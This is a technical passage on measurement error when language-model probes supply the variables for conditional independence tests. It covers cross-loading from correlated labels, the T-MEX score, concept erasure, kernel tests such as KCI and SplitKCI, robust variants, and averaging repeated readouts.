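A simple case shows how much cross-loading least-squares training produces from correlated labels. Suppose the representation contains a noisy trace of each opinion, R_X = X + E_X and R_Y = Y + E_Y, with independent errors of variance 0.25. If the opinions correlate r in the training data, the best linear food probe is proportional to

R_X + k·R_Y, where k = 0.25r / (1.25 − r²),

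and the best service probe is proportional to R_Y + k·R_X.

In the running example, r is 0.49, so k is about 0.12. Among diners in the same mood, whose opinions are independent, the readouts have a correlation of 2k/(1 + k²) ≈ 0.24. With only about 140 reviews, a test falsely rejects conditional independence 80% of the time, even if the researcher measures mood exactly. This happens even though the training sample is representative and no linear probe is more accurate. Using the second trace improves each probe only slightly, from 80% to 81% of variance explained.

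Klein varied the training correlation by resampling the reviews. When the two sentiments matched in 90% of training reviews, nine Qwen probes had statistically equivalent AUCs, but their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. The range for Gemma was 0.25 to 0.63. The sentiments match in roughly 73–80% of the original reviews.

A probe can also pick up an attribute that has no natural connection to its target. Product reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews. Klein trained sentiment probes on samples in which self-reference accompanied negative sentiment 90% of the time. Adding or removing a word such as "I" then moved the median probe's score by 12–17% of the gap between the classes. The same training correlation produced a shift of only 5–6% for negations such as "not", which are naturally more common in negative reviews.

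In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often positive sentiment occurred with science in the training data. The correlation between each probe and its own concept stayed steady until the correlation between positive sentiment and science passed 0.5. They suggest that with the best method, researchers may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

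A probe's correlation with its own concept is a weak test of cross-loading. When X and Y are independent, a cross-loading of 0.2 lowers that correlation only from 1 to 0.98. In Klein's restaurant reviews, a training correlation of 0.4 was enough to give the most accurate Qwen probes a sensitivity to food of 0.15 to 0.54.

### Shared error can hide a real dependence

If a disturbance raises one readout and lowers the other, it reduces their covariance. In the earlier case, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.19 because the readouts have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. If long reviews also raise the food readout and lower the service readout, and length accounts for 19% of the variance of each, the observed correlation is zero.

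Probes trained on one population and applied to another can produce the same result. In the example with two noisy traces, k has the same sign as the training correlation. If the opinions correlate −0.49 in the training reviews and 0.30 in the reviews under test, the readouts are almost exactly uncorrelated. A larger sample can overcome attenuation, but it does not help here. If the variables are jointly normal and the cancellation is exact, the readouts are independent, so a more flexible test would not help either.

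### The T-MEX score

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* treats learned representations as measurements and scores how well each one keeps to its intended target. The score, Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX), takes four steps:

1. Write a table with a 1 wherever a readout should respond to a target and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect a sample that has both the readouts and the true values of all the targets.
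3. For each readout and each target, test whether the two are independent given all the other targets. Enter 1 in a second table if the test rejects independence and 0 if it does not.
4. Count the cells in which the two tables differ.

The expected table for the two opinion probes has a 1 where a probe is paired with its own opinion and a 0 where it is paired with the other opinion. Suppose the opinions are independent and the food probe outputs X + 0.2Y plus independent noise of variance 0.25. This output has a correlation of 0.18 with the true service opinion. Conditioning on the true food opinion removes the X term and raises the correlation to 0.37. With 200 labelled reviews, the test will almost certainly reject conditional independence, which adds 1 to the score.

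A set of perfectly exclusive readouts can still have a score above zero because tests make mistakes. For M readouts, N targets and an expected table with K ones, the paper proves that

E[T-MEX] ≤ α(MN − K) + (1 − β)K,

where α is the significance level and β the minimum power. With two probes, a 5% level and 80% power, the bound is 0.05 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. The theorem assumes a separate sample for each test, but the bound also holds if all the tests use one sample, because the expected total is the sum of the expected mismatches in each cell.

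The paper tested the score in a simulation with five causally related variables. Invertible neural networks mixed three of them into the observed data, and a model had to recover only the first of the three. The table gives averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 observations. R² is the share of each variable's variance that the representation predicts.

| Representation | T-MEX (0 to 3) | R², first variable | R², second variable | R², third variable |
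|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trained for only 51 steps | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then mixed with the other two variables | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The score of 0.12 amounts to six mismatches in 50 data sets. If these were all false positives, the rate was 6%, close to the intended 5%. R² is misleading here. The fully trained representation predicts the second and third variables well only because they are related to the first, and deliberately mixing them in lowered both R² values. T-MEX also tracked the bias in causal effect estimates that used each representation to control for the first variable.

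A second experiment used videos of ants from a randomised trial of exposure to a pathogen. The paper trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming and kept those that were more than 80% accurate. It then tested whether each classifier's output depended on exposure, given the true behaviour. Classifiers that showed this dependence gave more biased estimates of the effect of exposure (p = 0.0047). The p-value overstates the evidence because the classifiers are not independent. They come from 240 configurations, each trained with ten random seeds, and all use the same image model and videos.

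Recovering the correct causal graph does not show that each readout measures only one variable. In another of the paper's simulations, a causal discovery algorithm found the correct graph in 77% of cases even though one of the three readouts mixed two variables.

T-MEX does not detect a disturbance shared by two probes unless the researcher includes it among the targets. If length shifts both opinion probes, the food readout is still independent of the service opinion given the food opinion, so every cell matches. A researcher who has the true values can check for a shared disturbance by regressing each readout on both targets and correlating the residuals.

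The recorded opinions used as true values also have to be accurate, because the test conditions on them. Suppose the food and service opinions correlate 0.49, the food probe is perfect, and the recorded food opinions have a reliability of 0.8. The partial correlation between the probe and the service opinion is then 0.24 instead of zero. With 200 reviews, the perfect probe fails the test about 94% of the time.

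### Balancing the training data

If all four combinations of good or bad food with good or bad service are equally common in the training data, r and k are both zero. Balancing each label separately is not enough. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and found that accurate ones often relied heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Balancing all four combinations also means discarding reviews. At the matching rates in Klein's reviews, and with service good half the time, the largest balanced subset contains about 40% of them.

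In Klein's three other main settings, balanced training kept the average shift of the most accurate probes within 0.08 of zero. It worked less well for the restaurant reviews, where the directions overlap. The median Qwen probe there had an average shift of 0.07, but individual scores moved by an average of 0.25 in one direction or the other. Researchers can balance only the attributes they have thought of and labelled.

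When balanced data are unavailable, a researcher can choose the probe that performs best on reviews where food and service sentiment disagree. When the two sentiments matched in 90% of training reviews, this choice reduced the probe's sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.26 for Gemma, and lowered AUC by about 0.01 or less.

### Separate inputs or models

A researcher could give one probe only the sentences about food and the other only the sentences about service. This stops the service text from affecting the food readout directly, but it fails for sentences that mention both, and the writer's style can still influence both readouts.

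Using a different language model for each readout removes errors specific to one model, but different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Two models with no publicly stated relationship gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

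*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure overstates the models' shared bias, because a forecast's error also depends on how the event happened to turn out, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability of every event would have perfectly correlated errors.

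These studies all compare models on the same questions, so the errors of a food readout from one model and a service readout from another may be less correlated than the errors in these studies. Using separate models does not solve the problem of correlated labels, because probes on two models can still cross-load if both are trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service correlate.

### Removing one direction before reading another

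A researcher can also erase the service opinion from the activations before training the food probe. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes two standard methods. INLP, which Canby and colleagues also tested, trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept and changes the activations as little as possible.

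That guarantee is a problem for an independence test, because after LEACE every linear readout of the activations is uncorrelated with the service opinion, whatever the true correlation. In the running example, if the representation holds both opinions exactly, the food readout becomes X − 0.49Y. Erasure hides a real dependence by changing the readout's correlation with Y from 0.49 to zero, and it creates a false one by changing their partial correlation given mood from zero to −0.44.

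Klein's version avoids this by estimating the unwanted direction from texts with the same target label, so the direction captures the effect of service with the opinion of the food held fixed. For a probe that distinguishes surgeons from nurses in biographies, this version lowered the sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 with equivalent AUC. In the restaurant reviews, combining it with selection on disagreeing cases brought the sensitivity down to 0.34 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma.

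Overlapping directions limit any linear method. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, projecting out one leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of the other. At the similarities Klein found, this is between 31% and 58%. An oblique projection can keep the wanted direction intact, but it amplifies some other activations, including any noise among them, by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 to 1.8 here.

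Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear traces of the concept, which a flexible probe or test may detect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that a later model may infer an erased concept from other information, particularly when the labels are correlated. In a simulation from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), nonlinear erasure kept predictions of the concept at chance. Variables unrelated to the concept survived almost perfectly, but a related variable became harder to recover as its dependence on the concept grew. A food probe would therefore lose the part of the food opinion that is related to service, which the test needs.

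## Kernel tests and their robust versions

A partial correlation detects only linear dependence, so researchers who suspect other forms often use kernel tests. These tests have to estimate how X and Y depend on Z, and errors in those estimates can produce false positives even when all three variables are measured exactly. Kernel tests labeled "robust" protect mainly against a few wildly wrong readouts, whereas probe noise usually puts a small error in every readout.

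### Kernels and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The most common kernel is the Gaussian,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the kernel's width. With a width of 1, readouts of 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and readouts of 0 and 3 have a similarity of 0.01. Every kernel is also the dot product of two lists of features, φ(x) · φ(x′). The Gaussian kernel's list is infinitely long, but a test needs only the dot products and never has to write the list out. The average of φ(x) over a distribution is its kernel mean. With a Gaussian kernel, no two distributions share a kernel mean, and the distance between two kernel means is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).

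HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between all features of X and all features of Y. To estimate it, a researcher builds a matrix of similarities between every pair of food readouts and another for the service readouts. The researcher then centres both matrices so that their rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry, and averages the products. The result is large if reviews with similar food readouts also tend to have similar service readouts. HSIC is also the squared MMD between the real pairs and pairs matched at random.

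A permutation test then compares this value with the values computed after shuffling the service readouts. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that this test's false positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, for any sample size and number of shuffles. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the test also detects any dependence once the sample is large enough.

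Ordinary shuffling does not work for a conditional test, because it breaks the link between service and mood as well as the link between service and food. If mood takes only a few values, the researcher can shuffle within each value. A continuous mood score rarely repeats, so there is almost nothing to shuffle within each value.

### The kernel conditional independence test

The kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which Kun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces the shuffling with regression:

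1. Regress the features of X on Z and keep the residuals, r_i = φ(x_i) − μ̂_X(z_i), where μ̂_X(z) is the predicted feature list at z. The usual method is kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and shrinks it towards zero to avoid overfitting.
2. Do the same for Y to obtain residuals s_i.
3. For every pair of reviews i and j, compute r_i · r_j, s_i · s_j and the similarity of their Z values, k_Z(z_i, z_j).
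4. Multiply the three numbers and average the products over all pairs:

   KCI = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} k_Z(z_i, z_j) (r_i · r_j)(s_i · s_j).

5. Compare the result with its distribution under conditional independence.

If Z explains everything that X and Y have in common, the two sets of residuals are unrelated at every value of Z and the average is close to zero. With Gaussian kernels and perfect regressions, the population value of KCI is zero only when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

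The null distribution in step 5 has no simple formula. One approximation, the *wild bootstrap*, gives each review a random sign, multiplies each pair's product by the signs of its two reviews, and averages again. Repeating this many times shows how large the average becomes by chance.

The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proposed in 2020, is simpler. It regresses X and Y themselves on Z, multiplies the two residuals for each review, and divides the average product by its standard error. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* shows that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. If the kernels for X and Y are the products x · x′ and y · y′, and the kernel on Z always equals 1, KCI estimates the square of the average product that GCM uses. The two tests still standardise the result differently.

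GCM's simplicity limits what it can detect. Suppose the residual covariance between X and Y equals sin(βZ), which changes sign with Z. It averages to zero over a standard normal Z, so GCM cannot detect it at any sample size. KCI can, because k_Z makes it compare reviews with similar values of Z. A weighted version of GCM recovers some of this ability by weighting regions of Z differently.

### The impossibility theorem

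Shah and Peters also proved a theorem that explains why every practical conditional independence test relies on assumptions about the data. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its power is at most α against every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. Such a test detects dependence no better than one that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α.

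*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* uses an example to show why conditional independence is hard to test. Let Z be a normal variable, let D be its thirtieth decimal digit, and let X and Y each equal D plus independent normal noise with variance 1. X and Y are independent given Z because Z determines D. But unless a test uses the thirtieth decimal, Z appears irrelevant and X and Y appear to have a correlation of about 0.89. For any conditionally dependent distribution, a similar construction gives a conditionally independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it at a given sample size. A test that rejects the dependent distribution must therefore also reject the independent one.

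The theorem does not apply to a test that assumes the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, say it is still unknown whether any test can bring the false positive rate down to α in the limit for each null distribution separately, at a speed that may depend on the distribution.

KCI often fails on ordinary data, and distributions this contrived do not explain why. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* traces the failures to the regressions that estimate the features' conditional means. If a researcher knew the true conditional means, a KCI test with a fixed threshold would have a guaranteed false positive rate at every sample size and would eventually detect any dependence. The paper's threshold is very cautious. With Gaussian kernels and a 5%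 level, it stays above 1, the largest value that KCI can take in the population, until the sample exceeds about 3,000. Still, this test shows that the theorem applies to KCI only because the researcher has to estimate the conditional means.

### False positives from regression error

Let Δ_X(Z) and Δ_Y(Z) be the errors of the two regressions at a given value of Z. Each residual contains its regression's error, so if both errors depend on Z, the residuals share a dependence on Z that the regressions were meant to remove. Under conditional independence, with product kernels for X and Y, the average value of KCI is

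E[k_Z(Z, Z′) Δ_X(Z) Δ_X(Z′) Δ_Y(Z) Δ_Y(Z′)],

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z. Nearby values of Z tend to have similar errors, so this average is usually positive. It stays fixed as the test sample grows, while the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Training the regressions on separate data does not prevent this.

In the running example, the true slope of each opinion on mood is 0.7. If ridge regression shrinks both estimates to 0.6, each residual contains 0.1 Z, so the residuals have a covariance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.01/0.52 ≈ 0.019. With about 21,000 reviews, GCM then falsely rejects 80% of the time. If more training data raises the estimates to 0.68, the false correlation falls to 0.0008, and the same rejection rate occurs at about 13 million reviews. Because the two errors multiply, shrinking both fivefold shrinks the false correlation about 25-fold.

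*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* tested the effect of overlap between the errors, using a Z with three coordinates. The false positive rate was 21% when X and Y depended on the same coordinate and 10% when they depended on different ones, because errors that vary with unrelated coordinates seldom coincide. The second rate was still above the usual 5% because KCI compares reviews with similar Z values, and both regressions can be wrong in the same region of Z. The test missed real dependence 0% and 8% of the time, respectively.

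### The kernel on the conditioning variable

Researchers had often reused a kernel from the regressions as k_Z. The same paper shows that this can be a poor choice, because the link between the residuals may vary with Z on a much finer scale than X and Y do. It derives KCI as a function of the width ℓ of k_Z when the residual covariance is sin(βZ). With β = 3, KCI is largest at ℓ ≈ 0.34. It falls to a fifth of that maximum at ℓ = 1 and to about one seventy-fifth at ℓ = 2, because a wider kernel averages over regions where the covariance has opposite signs. If the kernel is too narrow, too few pairs of reviews are similar enough to contribute to the statistic.

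The paper therefore chooses the width that maximises KCI relative to its standard deviation on a training sample. This improves power, but if the regressions are poor, it may select the width that best picks up their errors. In simulations with 200 test observations, regressions trained on 200 observations produced excess false positives at some widths, and the selection rule tended to favour those widths. With 1,000 training observations, the false positive rate stayed close to 5% at every width.

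### Reducing regression error

In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024), Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues developed SplitKCI to reduce the harm from regression errors. KCI uses the same estimate of μ_X in both residuals of the product r_i · r_j, so the estimate's random error is multiplied by itself and cannot average out. SplitKCI divides the training data in half, fits one regression to each half, and uses one fit for r_i and the other for r_j. The random errors of the two fits are independent, so their product averages to zero. Each fit is less accurate because it uses less data, but their analysis suggests that the benefit of splitting outweighs this loss. Splitting does not remove the shrinkage that ridge regression applies to both fits, which is the error in the example with slopes of 0.6.

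Only one of the two regressions has to be right in the limit. If the regression of Y on Z is correct, SplitKCI is zero under conditional independence and positive otherwise, whatever functions of Z the researcher subtracts from the features of X. The researcher can therefore use a simpler kernel for X, which needs less data, and train the regression for Y on extra observations that lack X.

Pogodin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 or 200 test observations and up to ten times as many training observations:

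- When X and Y were noisy copies of a point Z on a circle, SplitKCI's false positive rate approached 5% faster than KCI's. KCI controlled it poorly when only the regression for Y received more data.
- When the noise in X depended on the noise in Y but was uncorrelated with it, GCM kept to 5% but almost never detected the dependence. The kernel tests usually detected it, but SplitKCI reached a false positive rate of 5% only when both regressions received more data.
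- When Z had 40 dimensions, no test kept to 5%, although the kernel tests came much closer than GCM.

The last result is a warning for anyone who conditions on an embedding, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. Kernel regression also improves slowly with more data. Even in the best case that Pogodin and colleagues cite, its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training observations, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Their proof that the wild bootstrap is valid requires the size of the training set to grow faster than the square of the size of the test set, even under the most favourable smoothness assumptions. A researcher with a fixed number of labelled reviews may therefore do better to use most of them to fit the regressions.

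*Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the regressions with two neural networks, one that generates values of X from Z and one that generates values of Y from Z. The test measures the MMD between the real data and a version in which both networks supply the values. "Doubly robust" means that the test remains valid if the product of the two networks' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, as it does when both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4). The guarantee covers errors in learning the two distributions, but it assumes that the data are correct.

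### A sequential version

He and Sutherland adapted KCI to data that arrive in batches, so that a researcher can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test works like a series of bets against conditional independence. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λV after each batch, where λ is the share of wealth at stake and V is a payoff, never below −1, that tends to be positive if the new batch shows the same dependence as the earlier data. The researcher rejects conditional independence when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the average payoff under conditional independence is zero or less, the probability of ever rejecting it wrongly is at most α.

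Regression error can make the average payoff positive even under conditional independence. He and Sutherland prove that if this average is at most U_t in round t, the false positive rate over T rounds is at most

α · exp(Σ λ_t U_t).

If λ is 0.5 and U_t is 0.01 in every round, the bound is 8% after 100 rounds and reaches 100% after about 600. The formula for U_t contains the product of the two regression errors, which shrinks as training data accumulate, but it also contains terms for approximating the distribution of the payoff. Those terms do not shrink if the batch size is fixed. The proof therefore gives a useful guarantee only for a limited number of rounds, even if the regressions become perfect.

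The test performed better in experiments than this bound suggests. He and Sutherland compared it with three sequential tests designed for researchers who already have extra information about the distribution of the data. In one task, X was the shape of an object, Y was an image of it, and Z was a crop of that image. When the crop showed the whole object, the rest of the image added no information about its shape. The other tests still soon rejected conditional independence almost every time, while the new test kept its false positive rate much lower. In a simulation of a moving rat, the task was to test whether two groups of 100 neurons were independent given the animal's position and direction. The new test had high power and few false positives.

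### Regression error is not measurement error

Better regressions and more training data reduce regression error, but they do not remove measurement error in Z. In the running example, a mood readout with a reliability of 0.8 produces a false correlation of 0.16, which remains even with unlimited training data. About 300 reviews are enough for the test to falsely reject 80% of the time, compared with 21,000 when mood is measured exactly but the slopes are shrunken. Because the opinions are dependent given the readout, a more sensitive test or a better choice of k_Z makes the false rejection more likely.

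Standard checks of a test's false positive rate can miss false positives caused by measurement error. Pogodin and colleagues applied their test to car insurance data from four US states, where X is the price, Y is whether most residents of the neighbourhood belong to minorities, and Z is the recorded risk of the drivers. To simulate conditional independence, they grouped the data into 20 clusters by recorded risk and shuffled the prices within each cluster. KCI and SplitKCI both rejected at about the intended rate of 5%. On the unshuffled data, they rejected in all four states. The shuffling check suggests that regression error is unlikely to explain those rejections. It cannot detect the effect of error in the risk measure, because shuffling makes prices independent of neighbourhood given the *recorded* risk. If recorded risk is an imperfect measure of true risk, and true risk differs between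 neighbourhoods, some of the dependence found in the real data could come from measurement error.

### A few wildly wrong readouts

An empty review or a failed extraction can produce a wildly wrong readout. If such failures affect the two probes independently, they create no false dependence in an unconditional test. Failures that affect both probes at once can create false dependence, as when two opinion probes that normally give values between −3 and 3 both output 20 on an empty review.

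A few such reviews can decide the result of GCM. Let m of the n reviews have a residual product R that is far larger than all the others. The average product is then about mR/n and its standard deviation about R√(m/n), so the test statistic is about

√n · (mR/n) / (R√(m/n)) = √m.

Four empty reviews in a sample of 1,000 give a statistic of about 2, which is significant at the 5% level. One empty review gives a statistic of about 1, which can keep the test from detecting a real dependence.

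Bounded kernels limit this influence. A Gaussian similarity never exceeds 1, so an output of 20 counts as different from the rest, but no more different than an output of 10. For two independent standard normal readouts and kernels of width 1, the square root of HSIC is typically about 0.013 in a sample of 1,000. Four empty reviews shift it by at most about 0.006, which is too little to matter much.

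An outlying share ε of the data can shift a Gaussian kernel mean by at most √2 · ε. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses this property to limit how far outliers can move a fitted model, for example when 20% of 100 observations have moved by 8 units. The bound protects a test less, because a test rejects for smaller deviations as the sample grows. If 1% of reviews are empty, they shift the square root of HSIC by about 0.016 at any sample size. With 10,000 reviews, the square root of HSIC is typically only 0.004 under independence, so the test almost always rejects.

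Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, prove a similar result for tests of whether data fit a given model. The existing tests are not robust to any fixed amount of contamination. Even a bounded kernel may not limit the influence of one observation, because these tests multiply the kernel by the slope of the model's log-density, which for a normal model grows without limit far from the centre. A kernel that gives less weight to distant points limits this influence, but the tests still reject contaminated data once the sample is large enough.

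*Median-of-means estimates* replace the average in a kernel mean with the median of averages taken over blocks of the data. If three blocks average 0.1, −0.2 and 333, the median is 0.1, so the block that contains the failure has little effect. A list of features has no single median, so *MONK* (Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues, 2018) finds the kernel mean by solving an optimisation problem whose objective is a median over blocks. The method is most useful with unbounded kernels, where a single outlier can ruin the ordinary average.

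Their guarantee on the size of the estimate's error allows arbitrary corruption as long as the number of corrupted observations is somewhat below half the number of blocks. To tolerate corrupted observations numbering up to a quarter of the blocks, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 3,450 blocks and therefore more than 6,900 observations, of which about 860 can be corrupted. The guarantee covers estimates of kernel means and of the MMD, and a researcher who used them in a conditional independence test would still have to estimate the regressions.

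*Permutation tests with an allowance for corruption* keep the ordinary kernel average and raise the rejection threshold. Antonin Schrab and Ilmun Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2024. For HSIC, the allowance depends only on how far one review can move the statistic. With Gaussian kernels, replacing one review changes the square root of HSIC by less than 4/n, in the original data and in every shuffled version. If at most m reviews are corrupt, they raise the observed value by less than 4m/n and lower the threshold from shuffling by less than 4m/n. Adding 8m/n to the threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below α, whatever the corrupt values are.

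This protection reduces the test's power. Allowing for 10 corrupt reviews in 1,000 adds 0.08 to the threshold. A true correlation of 0.3 between two normal readouts gives a square root of HSIC of only 0.059 at width 1, so the robust test would almost always miss a correlation that the ordinary test would almost always find. If a researcher can identify the empty reviews, removing them is better.

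### Small errors in every readout

Median-of-means estimates and corruption allowances do not help if every readout is slightly wrong. If a probe adds 0.1 to every mood score, it adds 0.1 to every block average and therefore to their median. If the errors are random, median-of-means accurately estimates the kernel mean of the readouts, which differs from that of the targets. For the permutation test, m equals n because every readout is corrupted, so the allowance is 8. The test never rejects, because the population value of the square root of HSIC cannot exceed 1.

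Some robust tests cover small errors in every observation, because they tolerate any distribution within a given distance of the expected one. Liu and Briol's test subtracts a tolerance θ from its statistic. In large samples, this keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level for every distribution within distance θ of the model. In *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Sun and Zou (2022) start from training samples for two competing hypotheses and look for a test that performs well in the worst case over all distributions within a given MMD of each sample. Neither method tests conditional independence.

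A similar tolerance is possible for HSIC in principle. With Gaussian kernels, errors with root-mean-square sizes σ_U and σ_V change the population value of the square root of HSIC by at most

σ_U/ℓ_X + σ_V/ℓ_Y,

where ℓ_X and ℓ_Y are the kernel widths. This holds even if the two probes share an error. But it is too loose to be useful for most probes. With widths of 1 and errors of size 0.05 in standard normal variables, which is a reliability of 0.9975, the limit is 0.10. That is already larger than the 0.059 that a correlation of 0.3 produces.

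No general guarantee is possible for error in Z. In the example with the thirtieth decimal digit, rounding Z to 29 decimals introduces a measurement error smaller than 10⁻²⁹ but turns a conditional independence into a partial correlation of 0.89. The same construction can hide the link between any two variables in the far decimals of Z, so every dependent distribution is extremely close, in MMD, to a conditionally independent one. A test that controlled false positives for every distribution within some fixed MMD of conditional independence would therefore have to control them for all distributions, and it could never reject more often than its allowed false positive rate.

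A useful guarantee must therefore assume something about how X and Y depend on Z. In the linear fork, the dependence is smooth, and small errors have little effect. For example, a mood readout with a reliability of 0.99 produces a false partial correlation of 0.01. A researcher who makes such an assumption can estimate the effect of the error directly and has little need for a test that guards against the worst case.

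### What a wider kernel changes

Widening the kernels on X and Y makes a test less sensitive to noise, at the price of fine detail. Suppose normal error with variance σ² affects every readout. Averaged over the errors, the Gaussian similarity of two readouts is

(ℓ/√(ℓ² + 2σ²)) · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2(ℓ² + 2σ²))),

where x and x′ are the target values. The error therefore acts like a wider kernel on the exact values, multiplied by a factor below 1. The table uses an error variance of 0.43, which is a reliability of 0.7 for a target with variance 1:

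| Chosen width | Effective width on the targets | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 0.96 |

A kernel width of 0.3 is a poor choice here because it loses more than two thirds of the signal and gains no resolution. The noise has already blurred any detail finer than about 0.9, and no width can recover it. A width of 3 loses almost nothing to noise, but it spans most of the range of X and detects little beyond a steady trend. For a relationship that rises and falls, a width close to the size of the error is a reasonable starting point. This fits the earlier result from characteristic functions that independent error hides rapid variation more than slow variation.

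Widening k_Z does not protect against error in Z and can make the false positives worse. In the linear fork with a mood readout of reliability 0.8, the false covariance between the opinions is 0.098 at every value of the readout. A wide kernel on Z pools this covariance over all reviews. If the readout has variance 1 and the kernels on X and Y are plain products, KCI is about four times as large with a very wide k_Z as with a width of 0.34. A narrow k_Z reduces the false signal but also makes the test less able to detect real dependence that is similar across all moods.

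Error in Z also hides dependence that varies quickly with Z. If the residual covariance is sin(3Z) and the readout of Z has a reliability of 0.8, the part of the covariance that varies with the readout shrinks to exp(−0.9) ≈ 41% of its original size. The researcher may then miss a real dependence that changes with Z while finding a false one that is constant across Z.

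## Averaging repeated extractions

A researcher with a noisy mood probe can take several readouts of mood for each review and condition on their average. This reduces errors that differ between the readouts but leaves any error they share. In a large sample, even a small remaining error leads to false positives.

### Independent errors

Suppose k readouts of mood, Ẑ_j = Z + U_j, have independent errors with the same variance σ². The variances of independent errors add, and dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k². The error variance of the average is therefore

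kσ²/k² = σ²/k.

If a single readout has reliability λ, the average has reliability

λ_k = kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. Solved for k, it gives the number of repeats needed to reach a target reliability λ*:

k = λ*(1 − λ) / (λ(1 − λ*)).

*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark for language models, uses the formula this way to decide how many ratings each drawing needs. It calculates a single-rater reliability of 0.39 from an earlier collection of human ratings and sets a target of 0.75. This gives k = 4.7, so five ratings are enough.

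In the running example, with error only in the mood readout, four repeats raise the reliability from 0.80 to 0.94. The false partial correlation between the opinions falls from 0.16 to 0.05, by the fork formula from Zhang and colleagues. A test at the 5% level still rejects in about 39% of samples with 1,000 reviews, and almost always with 10,000. With k repeats and n reviews, the false correlation is roughly proportional to 1/k and the sensitivity of the test grows with √n, so k has to grow with √n to keep the false positive rate steady. Bringing the rate down to 6% takes 25 repeats with 1,000 reviews and about 80 with 10,000.

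Kim and Song (2024), in *Inference on Treatment Effects with Repeatedly Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls*, prove a similar result for regressions with many noisy control variables. Averaging a fixed number of measurements leaves a bias of β′Ωγ in the equation that identifies the effect, where β and γ are the effects of the controls on the two tested variables and Ω is the covariance matrix of the averaged errors. With four repeats in the running example, this bias is 0.7 × 0.0625 × 0.7 ≈ 0.03, which is the covariance that produces the false partial correlation of 0.05.

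The repeats do not have to be equally good. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives if the repeats are a random sample of possible ones and their errors are uncorrelated. In a small average, though, a poor repeat can make the error larger than that of the better readout alone. For example, averaging a readout with error variance 0.25 and one with error variance 1 gives an error variance of 1.25/4 ≈ 0.31.

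### The limit from correlated errors

Now suppose the errors of any two repeats have a correlation of ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part that all the repeats share, with variance ρσ², and an independent part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the independent part, so the error variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

The error variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however large k becomes. Averaging 1/ρ independent repeats would give that same variance, so if the errors correlate at 0.3, an unlimited number of repeats reduces error variance only as much as 3.3 independent ones would. The table shows the consequences for the running example with 1,000 reviews.

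| Repeats | False partial correlation, independent errors | False positive rate | False partial correlation, errors correlated 0.3 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.12 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 39% | 0.09 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 15% | 0.08 | 70% |
| 25 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.07 | 57% |
| No limit | 0 | 5% | 0.06 | 51% |

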